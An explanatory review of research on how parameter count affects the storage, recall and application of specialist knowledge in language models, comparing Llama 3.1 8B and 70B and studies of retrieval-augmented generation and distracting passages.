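# Model size and the use of specialist knowledge in large language models

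## What is a domain-knowledge bottleneck, and what could a larger model fix?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. An 8B model has about 8 billion parameters, and a 70B model has about 70 billion. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, when the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The model learns facts through this same process. If it can name the treatment for a disease, that is usually because the treatment appeared in the training text and predicting it correctly reduced the error.

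A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task or behaviour they want. They can also resume next-word training on text from a single field, which is called continued pretraining. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) did this in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, training general models of 1.5B to 14B parameters on billions of tokens of Portuguese web pages about law, medicine or accounting.

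Both kinds of training change the parameters. The alternative is to leave them unchanged and put reference material into the context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers. This material is supplied knowledge, while stored knowledge is what the model can draw on from its parameters alone. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies knowledge automatically by searching a document collection and adding the passages it finds to the prompt. The search can miss the relevant passage, so experimenters who want to study only how a model uses a text give it an oracle passage, chosen because it contains the answer.

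A model has a domain-knowledge bottleneck when it writes and reasons well enough for a job in some field but fails at it because it doesn't know the field's facts and rules. The problem is worst in low-resource domains, which are fields and languages with little training text. Rare diseases are a common example. *Decoding Rarity* (2025), a review of language models in this area, counts over 7,000 distinct disorders and describes patient data as scarce and knowledge as scattered across unconnected sources. Local law is another example. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that models that do well on bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and lower courts' procedural rules.

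Such facts belong to the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in training text. Badhe and colleagues collect several reasons why pretraining loses them. On average, a fact influences the parameters in proportion to how often it appears, so a rare fact produces a few irregular updates, which later training on more common material can overwrite. Tokenizers built around English also split rare names, and words from smaller languages, into many fragments. And where the true answer is rare, a model can often lower its prediction error by producing something generic and likely instead, which results in a fluent but wrong answer.

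### Three ways to get one question wrong

Suppose a clinician asks a model which drug to start in a patient who has a tremor and Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. The model recommends only zinc, which limits copper uptake. Broadly, guidelines allow zinc for patients without symptoms but call for a drug that removes copper from the body once there are symptoms.

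One possible cause is a storage failure, where the model never learned the recommendation because the training text lacked it or mentioned it too rarely for a model of that size. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) raises the possibility that a model misses a rare condition because it has no knowledge of it.

It could also be a recall failure, where the parameters hold the recommendation but the clinician's question does not bring it out. The two look the same from the outside. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave a model the original article text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question with that context. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's gradable answers to either task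 were right. Then they asked about the same fact without the article text, in four ordinary questions, and counted it as known only if the model passed all four. Two of the four questions ran in the reverse direction. A model may be able to answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

That asymmetry could matter a good deal in medicine, because textbooks mostly list the signs of each disease, while a clinician making a diagnosis has to work from the signs to the disease. Calderon and colleagues tested encyclopedia facts, though, so applying their finding to medicine is an extrapolation.

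The remaining possibility is an application failure, where the guideline is in the prompt but the model's answer still goes against it. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 3,200 patient scenarios from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. In some runs, they gave Google's Gemini models the entry that the scenario was based on. One patient had a trapped nerve in the lower back and measurable weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. With the whole entry in the prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually delayed or declined the scan because it applied a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain of under six weeks. With only the relevant section in the prompt, it ordered the scan in most runs.

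The line between recalling knowledge and applying it is not perfectly sharp. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise a guideline recommendation reflected in a conversation, and separately whether the models' own advice followed it. They gave the models no guideline text. Llama 3 8B recognised 79% of the recommendations and followed 22%. GPT-5 also recognised 79%, but followed 63%. These two models differ in far more than size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count. It does show that two models can recognise guidelines equally well but differ widely in how often they follow them when advising a patient.

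An ordinary test score doesn't show why a model failed. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the findings of 145 real hospital patients, about 128 findings each, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, listed the right disease about 40% of the time. The prompts included no reference text, so a miss could mean that the model had never stored the disease, that it failed to recall the disease from the findings, or that it weighed the findings badly, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

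### Why more parameters would help unevenly

The case for size is most direct for storage, since more parameters mean more room. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating performance to model size, training data or computing power. The computation needed for training is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

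so on a fixed budget a bigger model has to make do with less text. Roberts and colleagues trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine budgets and looked for the best size on each. For knowledge questions the best size was larger than the one that best predicted general text. For programming tasks, their stand-in for reasoning, it was smaller, with more training text. On the smallest budget they also varied the mix of training text, and at equal shares of relevant text knowledge still favoured more parameters. Their guess is that facts are harder to compress than code. The experiments stop at 8B, where the comparison of most interest here begins, but *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise finds that factual recall rises with both parameter count and the frequency of a topic in training text. Size has an obvious limit all the same. No number of parameters will store a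 guideline that came out after the developers had collected their text.

The case that a larger model improves recall is weaker. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that storage failures fell from 85% of facts at 1B parameters to 23% at 27B, while recall failures took a growing share, peaking at 40% when the models answered directly. They conclude that scaling adds to what a model stores without necessarily improving access to it. Part of the growth in recall failures is arithmetic, because a model that has stored at most 15% of the facts cannot fail to recall more than 15% of them. But even much stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts and still could not directly recall between a quarter and a third. When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly,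 without needing extra parameters.

The effect of model size on application is the hardest to predict from first principles. A larger model does more computation on every token of the guideline and the question, which should help it match a patient to the right branch of the guideline. But if following a guideline is more like programming than like answering trivia questions, the results of Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may depend as much on the amount and kind of training as on size.

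### The Llama 8B and 70B pair

Isolating the effect of size requires two models that differ in little else. Many researchers use the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. Newer models have long outperformed both, but that matters little for this comparison. The choice between the two also depends on the available hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory and typically fits on one graphics card, while the 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes and typically needs several.

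*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) confirms most of the facts needed for the comparison. Both models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its "size" could mean either the total count or the smaller active count.) The two models share a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and have similar pretraining recipes, using about 15 trillion tokens of data. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's specifications, lists over 15 trillion tokens and a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 for each.

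If the 70B model reliably answers an obscure question and the 8B model cannot, the fact was very probably in the text that both trained on, and the smaller model either did not store it or cannot recall it.

The pair is still not a pure test of parameter count:

- The larger model is both deeper and wider. It has 80 layers against 32, and represents each token with 8,192 numbers against 4,096. Its peak learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was half as high.
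- With the same amount of text, nearly nine times the parameters means nearly nine times the training computation. A gap between the two models is a gap in computing power as well.
- The 8B model saw about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the 70B about 210. The Llama Team deliberately trained its smaller models for much longer than would be the most efficient use of computing power. The 8B is therefore a strong model for its size, and a less thoroughly trained one would probably trail by more.
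- The Llama Team used its 405B flagship to improve the smaller models after pretraining. The assistant versions, which most people test, thus owe something to a much larger model, and this may narrow the gap between them.

Tan and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, which was released in April 2024, before Llama 3.1 8B. Meta intended it for use in English, even though its pretraining data was multilingual. In a study of smaller languages, the effect of this focus on English could easily be mistaken for an effect of model size.

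### Measuring what supplied material adds

The simplest measure is the gain from supplied knowledge: a model's score with the reference material minus the same model's score without it. It has a built-in problem. A model that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points, however well it uses the material. A second measure allows for this by dividing the gain by the room that was left, which gives the share of the remaining gap closed:

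(with − without) / (100 − without)

In an invented example, an 8B model scores 20 out of 100 on a specialist test and 50 with the reference text in the prompt, while a 70B model goes from 40 to 65. The smaller model gains more points (30 against 25), but the larger model closes more of its gap to a perfect score: 25 of 60 points, or 42%, against 30 of 80, or 37.5%. The larger model's final score is also still 15 points higher.

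If each question is scored as right or wrong, and the material never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the second measure is the fraction of previously missed questions that the model answers correctly with the material. If the material does make some right answers wrong, those are subtracted from the newly correct answers before the fraction is calculated.

Education researchers call this ratio Hake's normalized gain and use it to compare classes that start a course at different levels. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) warns that it is biased in favour of groups with higher starting scores. A 70B model normally starts higher than an 8B one, so the ratio may overstate its gain. The ratio could also understate that gain, because the questions a larger model still misses are likely to be the harder ones. Near the top of the scale, small changes in score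 move the ratio a lot. For example, going from 98 to 99 closes half the gap.

Real results can come out either way, as in the scores Bergamaschi and colleagues report for Gemini models. The study compares model tiers, the smaller Flash Lite and the larger Flash, rather than parameter counts. The supplied text is the relevant section of the reference entry.

| Model | Score without | Score with | Gain (points) | Gap closed |
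|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (invented) | 20 | 50 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 70B (invented) | 40 | 65 | 25 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 71.6 | 86.1 | 15 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 | 96.2 | 13 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.1 | 88.4 | 14 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.9 | 94.1 | 17 | 75% |

3.1 Flash Lite and 3.8 Flash show the same pattern as the invented example, but they are also several versions apart. Of the two models at version 3.5, the larger does better on every measure, including points gained.

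"Scale helps" can mean that a larger model gains more points from reference material, that the material closes more of its remaining gap, or that the larger model ends up with the higher score. In the invented example, the first is false and the other two are true. A clinician choosing between two models mostly needs to know the final scores. A hospital that already runs the 8B model and is deciding whether to connect it to a guideline library needs to know the gain, which may well be larger for the smaller model.

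## How much more specialist knowledge does a larger model hold?

Even the 8B model has far more room than a specialist field needs, judging by storage capacity alone. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training small models on text about invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. No detail could be used to guess another, so the researchers could calculate exactly how many bits of information there were to store, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A birth city drawn from 200 options takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a whole biography takes 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

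They then used each model's prediction errors to work out how much it had learned. A model that has learned nothing about a person spreads its probability over all 200 cities, while one that has stored the fact puts nearly all of it on the right city. Adding up these differences and dividing by the number of parameters gave about 2 bits per parameter, and never more than 2.3. This held for models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or wide, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could also use their stored facts to answer the same questions about the other half, though models filled to the limit lost some accuracy.

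At 2 bits per parameter, an 8B model can store 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes), and a 70B model can store 17.5 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7B model has room for more than the combined knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. A specialist field with a million facts of 50 bits each would need 50 million bits, or about 0.3% of the 8B model's capacity. Fifty bits per fact is generous, since that would cover one of the invented biographies.

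The figure of 2 bits is uncertain. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 3.6 bits using a different method, which included training models on random data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits. Both estimates come from models no larger than 1.5B, so applying them to 8B and 70B models is an extrapolation. Still, either figure leaves ample room for a million facts.

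Compressing a model can also reduce how much knowledge it holds. People often store each parameter in fewer bits so that a large model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference to the capacity of the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained, but going to 4 cut it to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A 70B model compressed to 4 bits could still hold about three times as much knowledge as an uncompressed 8B model.

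### Why rare facts are missing anyway

Researchers have long linked models' failure to learn more rare facts, despite having so much room, to how often those facts appear in the training text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that larger models reproduced more of their training text word for word, and that models reproduced more of the passages that had been duplicated more often. *Predictable Confabulations* credits two studies from 2023 with extending this to facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the subject. Mallen and colleagues found that models could reliably answer from their parameters only when the subject was popular, and needed retrieval for the rest.

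Too little repetition is part of the explanation. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity halved to about 1 bit per parameter. The surrounding text had a much larger effect. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other invented people, each mentioned too rarely for the models to learn anything about them. This filler reduced capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times. Even when each appeared 1,000 times, capacity was slightly lower than with 100 appearances and no filler. Filler that repeatedly described the same thousand people did no harm. The web contains plenty of the harmful kind, which is varied detail that never recurs.

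Even this doesn't fully explain the problem. At 0.05 bits per parameter, an 8B model could still store 400 million bits, and the million specialist facts would take up only an eighth of that.

Specialist facts compete with everything else in the training text for space in a model. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares training to packing a knapsack. Training favours whatever lowers the average prediction error most for the capacity it takes up. A fact that appears once in billions of tokens barely affects the average, so a small model lowers its error more by predicting ordinary web text slightly better. Web text is so varied that a model can always use more capacity to predict it better, but the benefit shrinks as the model grows. Beyond a certain size, extra capacity lowers the error more if it goes to the rarer facts,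 and the model starts to learn them.

Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on web text mixed with invented biographies. With the proportion of biographies fixed, accuracy on them stayed near zero as model size increased, then rose abruptly to over 60%. A model of 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from biographies that made up a fifth of its training text, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The proportion needed for a model to learn the biographies fell with model size along a power law, and the same relationship held for real facts from Wikipedia. Removing some of the biographies at random led the model to memorise more of them in total, because the remaining ones then appeared more often.

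Besides having more room, larger models can therefore learn facts that a smaller model would hardly ever pick up from the same text. The jump is probably abrupt only because every biography in the experiment was equally common. Real facts vary widely in frequency and would cross the threshold at different model sizes, so the average over many facts should improve smoothly. Nobody has measured where the threshold lies for a particular rare disease in an 8B or 70B model.

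### Recall as a signal above noise

*Predictable Confabulations* offers a different explanation, based on interference between stored facts, and uses it to derive a formula for predicting recall.

A model represents a concept as a direction in a space. There are many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and they overlap, which is known as superposition. When the model reads out one concept, it also picks up a little of the others.

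A model represents concepts as directions in a space of N dimensions. If these directions are placed more or less at random, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√N. This overlap is noise, so larger models, which have more dimensions, have less of it. A concept's signal is how strongly the model has learned it, and this increases with how often the concept appears in training. The model recalls a concept if its signal is stronger than the noise.

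The researchers estimated from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, that the frequency of the k-th most common concept is proportional to about 1/k^1.23, which leaves a long tail of rare concepts. If we rank all facts by frequency, the model recalls those above a cut-off set by the noise level and loses those below it. Adding parameters moves the cut-off further down the list.

Suppose that both the signal and the number of dimensions follow power laws. The share of facts recalled is then a power of model size multiplied by a power of topic frequency, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two. A share can't go above 1, so the researchers put the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

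quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters, evidently in billions, because a raw count would put every prediction close to 1. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex. The researchers used it as a proxy for the topic's frequency in the training text, which they could not count.

The three numbers in the formula come from fitting it to data. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy (8.6 million works) to preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). An automated service compared each reference with real records and marked it down for contradictions in the title, authors, year or other details. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant, and the quality score is the product of the two scores. The fit uses 3,661 references from 16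 dense models with 1B to 405B parameters. Size and topic frequency together account for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60), and size alone accounts for 42%.

The sigmoid formula is useful for prediction, but its good fit doesn't confirm the theory behind it. The researchers chose the sigmoid partly for convenience, and they can't measure the separate power laws. The competition for capacity that Gu and colleagues describe would also make rare facts appear only in larger models.

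### From 8B to 70B

In the formula, going from 8B to 70B adds about 1.39 to z. To get the same increase from topic frequency, the literature on the topic would have to be about a thousand times larger. Here is what the formula predicts for three of the study's topics:

| Topic | Scholarly works | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,000 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
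| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The 70B model does better on every topic, but the gap between common and rare topics doubles, from 0.22 to 0.44. The rare topic gains more in relative terms, since its score more than triples, to a still poor 0.15, while the common topic's score a little more than doubles. By the formula, the gap widens until about 200 billion parameters, then starts to close as the common topics approach the maximum.

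*Predictable Confabulations* estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, roughly 30 times the size of the largest model in the study. Solving the formula with the published coefficients gives about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations, but both are far larger than any model someone could choose today. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

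Averaged over all topics, the Llama 3.1 models scored 0.32 at 8B, 0.61 at 70B and 0.64 at 405B. For a topic of average frequency (about 38,000 works, the geometric mean), the formula predicts 0.15, 0.41 and 0.69. The predicted gain from 8B to 70B is close to the actual one (0.26 against 0.29), although both models scored higher than predicted. From 70B to 405B, the formula predicts a gain of 0.28, far more than the actual 0.03. Another developer's fine-tuned version of the 405B model scored 0.70, so the original's weak result may have as much to do with fine-tuning as with what the model had stored.

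The references also show that larger models hold more knowledge of the less famous literature. The service could fully verify 30% of the 8B model's references and 63% of the 70B model's. Among the correct references that the researchers could match in OpenAlex, the 8B model's typical paper had 2,419 citations, while the 405B model's had 806. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1B model were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

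Scores also vary widely between models of the same size. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 0.05 with reasoning switched off, against 0.32 for Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's later Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, against 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B. That difference of 0.16 is more than half the 0.29 gain from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 70B.

There are several reasons not to carry the formula straight over to medicine or law:

- All the topics and references were in English, and the study tested no other kind of fact. References have a standard format, and they may be unusually common in training text.
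- The study is correlational. The researchers could not vary how often a topic appeared in training while keeping everything else the same.
- The models could choose which papers to name. On a broad topic, ten famous papers are enough for a high score, so 0.58 on climate change doesn't mean that a model knows 58% of the literature. A clinician asking about a particular patient doesn't let the model choose the question.

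### Asking a model for everything it knows

*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to extract as many facts as possible from the Llama 3.1 models in three areas of machine learning, instead of using fixed questions, which cover only what a test's designers thought to ask. A program had each model split an area into subfields, split those again, and list facts about each part until few new ones appeared. Other models then removed duplicates and statements with no real content. To compare the sizes, the researchers pooled the valid statements from all three models and calculated each model's share of the pool, which they call recall. Average recall was 27.3% for the 8B model, 36.9% for the 70B and 39.0% for the 405B.

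These figures again show steady gains that level off, but they mainly measure how many different valid statements a model can produce before it runs out. They add up to only 103%, so at most about 3% of the pooled statements can have come from more than one model. If the 70B model had listed everything the 8B model did and more, the total would be much higher. The 70B model produced about a third more valid statements than the 8B, but the smaller model may still know the facts that only the larger one listed.

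Yang and colleagues used the same method to compare two models of equal size, the general version of Qwen 2.5 7B and a version tuned for programming. The programming version covered less in all three areas: 42% against 58% in deep learning, 40% against 61% in machine learning systems, and 34% against 67% in probabilistic methods, the area furthest from programming. Its first answers in the two areas closer to programming were slightly more accurate, but accuracy dropped as the questioning went on. The differences in coverage are at least as large as the one between the 8B and 70B Llama models. Someone who picks a specialised model for its reputation in one field may therefore get one that holds much less knowledge of a neighbouring field.

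Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, ran a similar test on 20 newer models, using 500 randomly chosen subjects from Wikipedia. They prompted each model for all the information it had on each subject, then checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. Their score combines the accuracy of the statements with how much of the reference material they cover. For the ten models with published sizes, the score rose with the logarithm of the parameter count (a correlation of 0.81). Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 0.09 at 4B to 0.20 at 12B and 0.22 at 27B. Again there were large exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scored 0.12, well below the 12B Gemma.

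No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts, but the models left out some facts they had stored. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, its coverage rose from 17% to 31% with no change in its parameters. At low effort, it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects. Open-ended tests like these therefore give a lower limit on what a model has stored.

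Llama 4 Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, and how much knowledge such a model stores seems to depend on its total parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts that used under 9% of their parameters for each token. Given enough training, dense models with the same total stored only 1.3 times as much. In *Predictable Confabulations*, mixture-of-experts models also follow roughly the same trend as dense ones when size is measured by total parameters. Scout's 109 billion parameters should therefore have been an advantage, so its low score must have some other cause.

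### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

In the references test, the researchers could only estimate how often a topic appeared in a model's training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses exact counts, which were possible because the developers of the OLMo 2 models it tests have published the training text. The questions were multiple-choice and covered people, places and concepts whose names appeared exactly once in that text, very frequent ones and, for comparison, news from after the models' release. Random guessing would score 25%.

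| Questions about | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names seen once | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| Frequent names | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Later news | 33.9% | 38.2% | 43.6% |

Here the gap between common and rare names shrinks as the models get larger, from 33 points to 24. This doesn't really contradict the widening gap in the references study. The OLMo models were already close to the maximum on common names, so they had little room to improve. Picking an answer from a list is also much easier than producing an exact title and a list of authors from memory.

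Some of the gain on rare names may not come from stored knowledge. On the news questions, the 32B model scored about 10 points higher than the 7B, although no model could have stored the answers and the researchers had removed any question that a model could answer without the options. Larger models are evidently better at ruling out implausible options. If that skill helps as much with the rare names, it could account for about two-thirds of the 15-point improvement there. Some of the names may also have appeared elsewhere in the training text under another spelling, which an exact search would miss.

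Ye and colleagues argue that the smaller models hold more knowledge than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. For names seen once, the classifier scored 84% on the 7B model, while the model chose the right answer only 54% of the time. The researchers warn against comparing these two scores directly because they measure different things. They instead compare how each measure ranks across conditions, and find that the mismatch between internal activity and answers is smaller in larger models.

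Calderon and colleagues have clearer evidence that rare facts are hard to recall, although it comes from a much stronger model. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. But without reasoning first, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored and only 63% of the rare ones. Most models also did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but they had no particular trouble when they could choose from a list.

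In smaller models, storage is still a large part of the problem. The 4B Gemma model had a much wider gap between popular and rare facts in what it had stored. A 70B model will therefore probably hold more of a field's rare facts in its parameters than an 8B model, but a plain question may still fail to bring them out. Either model could recall more when given, for example, a list of candidate diagnoses instead of an open question, though none of these studies tested that in medicine.

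### The claim that scale stops helping

By contrast, Marín (2025) concludes in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* that going beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters adds very little for knowledge-intensive work with OPT and Pythia, two older families of open models. He tested models with up to 30 billion parameters. On what he calls a knowledge task, accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, even though prediction error on the task fell by 31%. The models' arithmetic did improve, from 2% to 31%.

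The test is a poor measure of knowledge. Its 250 mathematics questions, from subjects including college mathematics and abstract algebra, came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and they require calculation and reasoning as well as facts. The scores were also below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that none of the models could do the task. If so, the test can't show whether the larger models know more. In a separate experiment, Marín reports starting MMLU scores of 50% and 44% for two of the same OPT models. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are consistent with a test of only 16 questions.

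The models' age matters as well. OPT dates from 2022 and Pythia from 2023, and Marín ran his experiments in January 2024. Developers trained these models on a few hundred billion tokens at most, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. Most specialist facts appear only a handful of times, if at all, in so little training data, and a 30B model's extra capacity can't make up for that.

There is also direct evidence against a ceiling built into the design of these models. Gu and colleagues saw memorisation jump with size in models that used the Pythia architecture and were trained from scratch on text containing enough of the relevant facts. Marín leaves open whether his result extends to Llama. On the references test, the 70B Llama model scored nearly twice as high as the 8B.

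## Do larger models read supplied facts more reliably?

Storing a rare fact takes a large model or a lot of repetition in training, but anyone can put the fact into the prompt. Finding an answer that a passage states outright is much easier than reasoning from new material. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how well small models find such answers.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. Each model first answered without help, to separate the questions it knew from those it didn't, and then answered again with an oracle passage, one that contains the answer. With the passage, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it hadn't known and only 58.4% of those it had. At 1.5B the figures were 10% and 43%, and the 360M model answered nothing correctly.

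Pandey concludes that models of this size mostly fail to use retrieved information, and suggests that reaching 50% on the unknown questions may take more than 7B parameters. This suggestion is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, was tested only with ordinary search results and not with oracle passages. If the trend from 1.5B to 7B continued, scores would reach 50% at around a quadrillion parameters, which suggests that something other than size was limiting them.

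*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 7B and 72B on 3,000 questions, partly from the same two collections that Pandey used. With an oracle passage, the smallest model did slightly better than the others, with a success rate of 95.9%, compared with 92.3% for the 7B model and 91.8% for the 72B model.

Or also wanted to separate what a model reads from what it already knows, and did so with a measure called normalised context utilisation. It starts from the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, which consists of k tokens:

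S = −(1/k) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token k)]

Each P is the probability that the model gives to the next correct token. If the model is certain of the answer, S is zero. Dividing by k makes S an average per token, so that long answers don't automatically look more uncertain. Or calculates S without the passage and again with it:

utilisation = (S without − S with) / S without

The result is the share of the original uncertainty that the passage removes, much like a gain in score divided by the room left for improvement. Negative values are set to 0, so a passage that makes the model less sure of the right answer counts the same as one that has no effect.

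For example, if the right answer is a single token, utilisation is 0.86 whether the token's probability rises from 10% to 73% or from 50% to 91%. Two models with equal utilisation can therefore differ in how likely they are to answer correctly. The three Qwen models averaged 0.864, 0.864 and 0.868.

### Why the two results differ

Neither paper cites the other, so any explanation has to be inferred from their methods. The most important difference is probably the passages.

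Pandey drew the oracle passages from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, split into 100-word passages. A passage qualified if it contained the answer as a string of text. For example, one question was which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, and a passage about Danish football would qualify if it contained the word "Denmark".

Two of Pandey's figures suggest that this happened often. The sample was only 2% of Wikipedia, yet it held a qualifying passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions, which is surprisingly many even if some of the facts appear in several articles. And a passage that really answers a question should usually rank near the top when a search program orders the whole sample by closeness in meaning to the question, but a passage containing the answer appeared in the top 20 for only 23% of questions.

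Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, but reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% changed the results by at most one point. But removing 15% would also change little if most of the passages were unhelpful.

Some of the failures may have been sensible responses. About a quarter of the 7B model's failures were refusals. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, a 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context. It had been told to answer from the context, so this was the right response if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber for some other reason. The same instruction could explain some of the cases where a model answered a question correctly on its own but not with search results. It can't explain all of them, because a 3B model that Pandey allowed to fall back on its own knowledge still did worse with search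 results than without.

Pandey's exact-match scoring matters less. A full sentence naming Canberra as the capital of Australia counted as wrong, but accepting such answers would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions only from 14.6% to about 21%.

Or's scoring was lenient. A model succeeded if it gave the tokens of the correct answer an average probability above 5%, so it could put 90% on a wrong answer and still succeed. Without the passages, which were the evidence supplied with each question collection, the 1.5B model succeeded on 53.6% of questions and the 72B model on 55.9%. Since this scoring shows so little difference in what the two models know, it is unlikely to detect a difference in how well they read. However, the utilisation figures don't depend on the 5% rule, and they also change little with model size.

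| | Pandey | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Any text containing the answer string | Evidence supplied with the question |
| Counted as correct | Exact match | Average token probability above 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with passage | About 23% of all questions | 92.3% of all questions |

The 23% combines Pandey's results for known and unknown questions.

In a third study, *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave the same 7B model questions from Natural Questions, one of the same collections, along with the passages that the collection marks as evidence. They accepted any response that contained the reference answer, and the model got 82.4% right. Looser scoring accounts for only a few points of the difference from Pandey's result. The most likely explanation for most of the difference is the quality of the passages.

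Even much smaller models can do this task. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) reports that Google's Flan-T5-small, with about 80 million parameters, reached 78.1% when given oracle passages.

Amiraz and colleagues also tested models with only the evidence passage in the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.6%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.6% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.1%. The models come from different Llama releases, so they differ in more than size, but there is no sign that 70B parameters help with reading one short, relevant passage. The similar scores also suggest that the test itself limits how high models can score, for example because questions are ambiguous or reference answers leave out valid alternatives.

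### Irrelevant passages

Searches usually return some passages that don't help. To measure how distracting such a passage is, Amiraz and colleagues gave it to a model with a question and told the model to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. They called the passage hard if the probability that the model answered anyway was above 80%, and weak if it was below 20%. Then they added a hard or weak passage to a prompt that already contained the evidence.

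| Llama model | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 82.6% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| With weak distractor | 79.4% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| With hard distractor | 71.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

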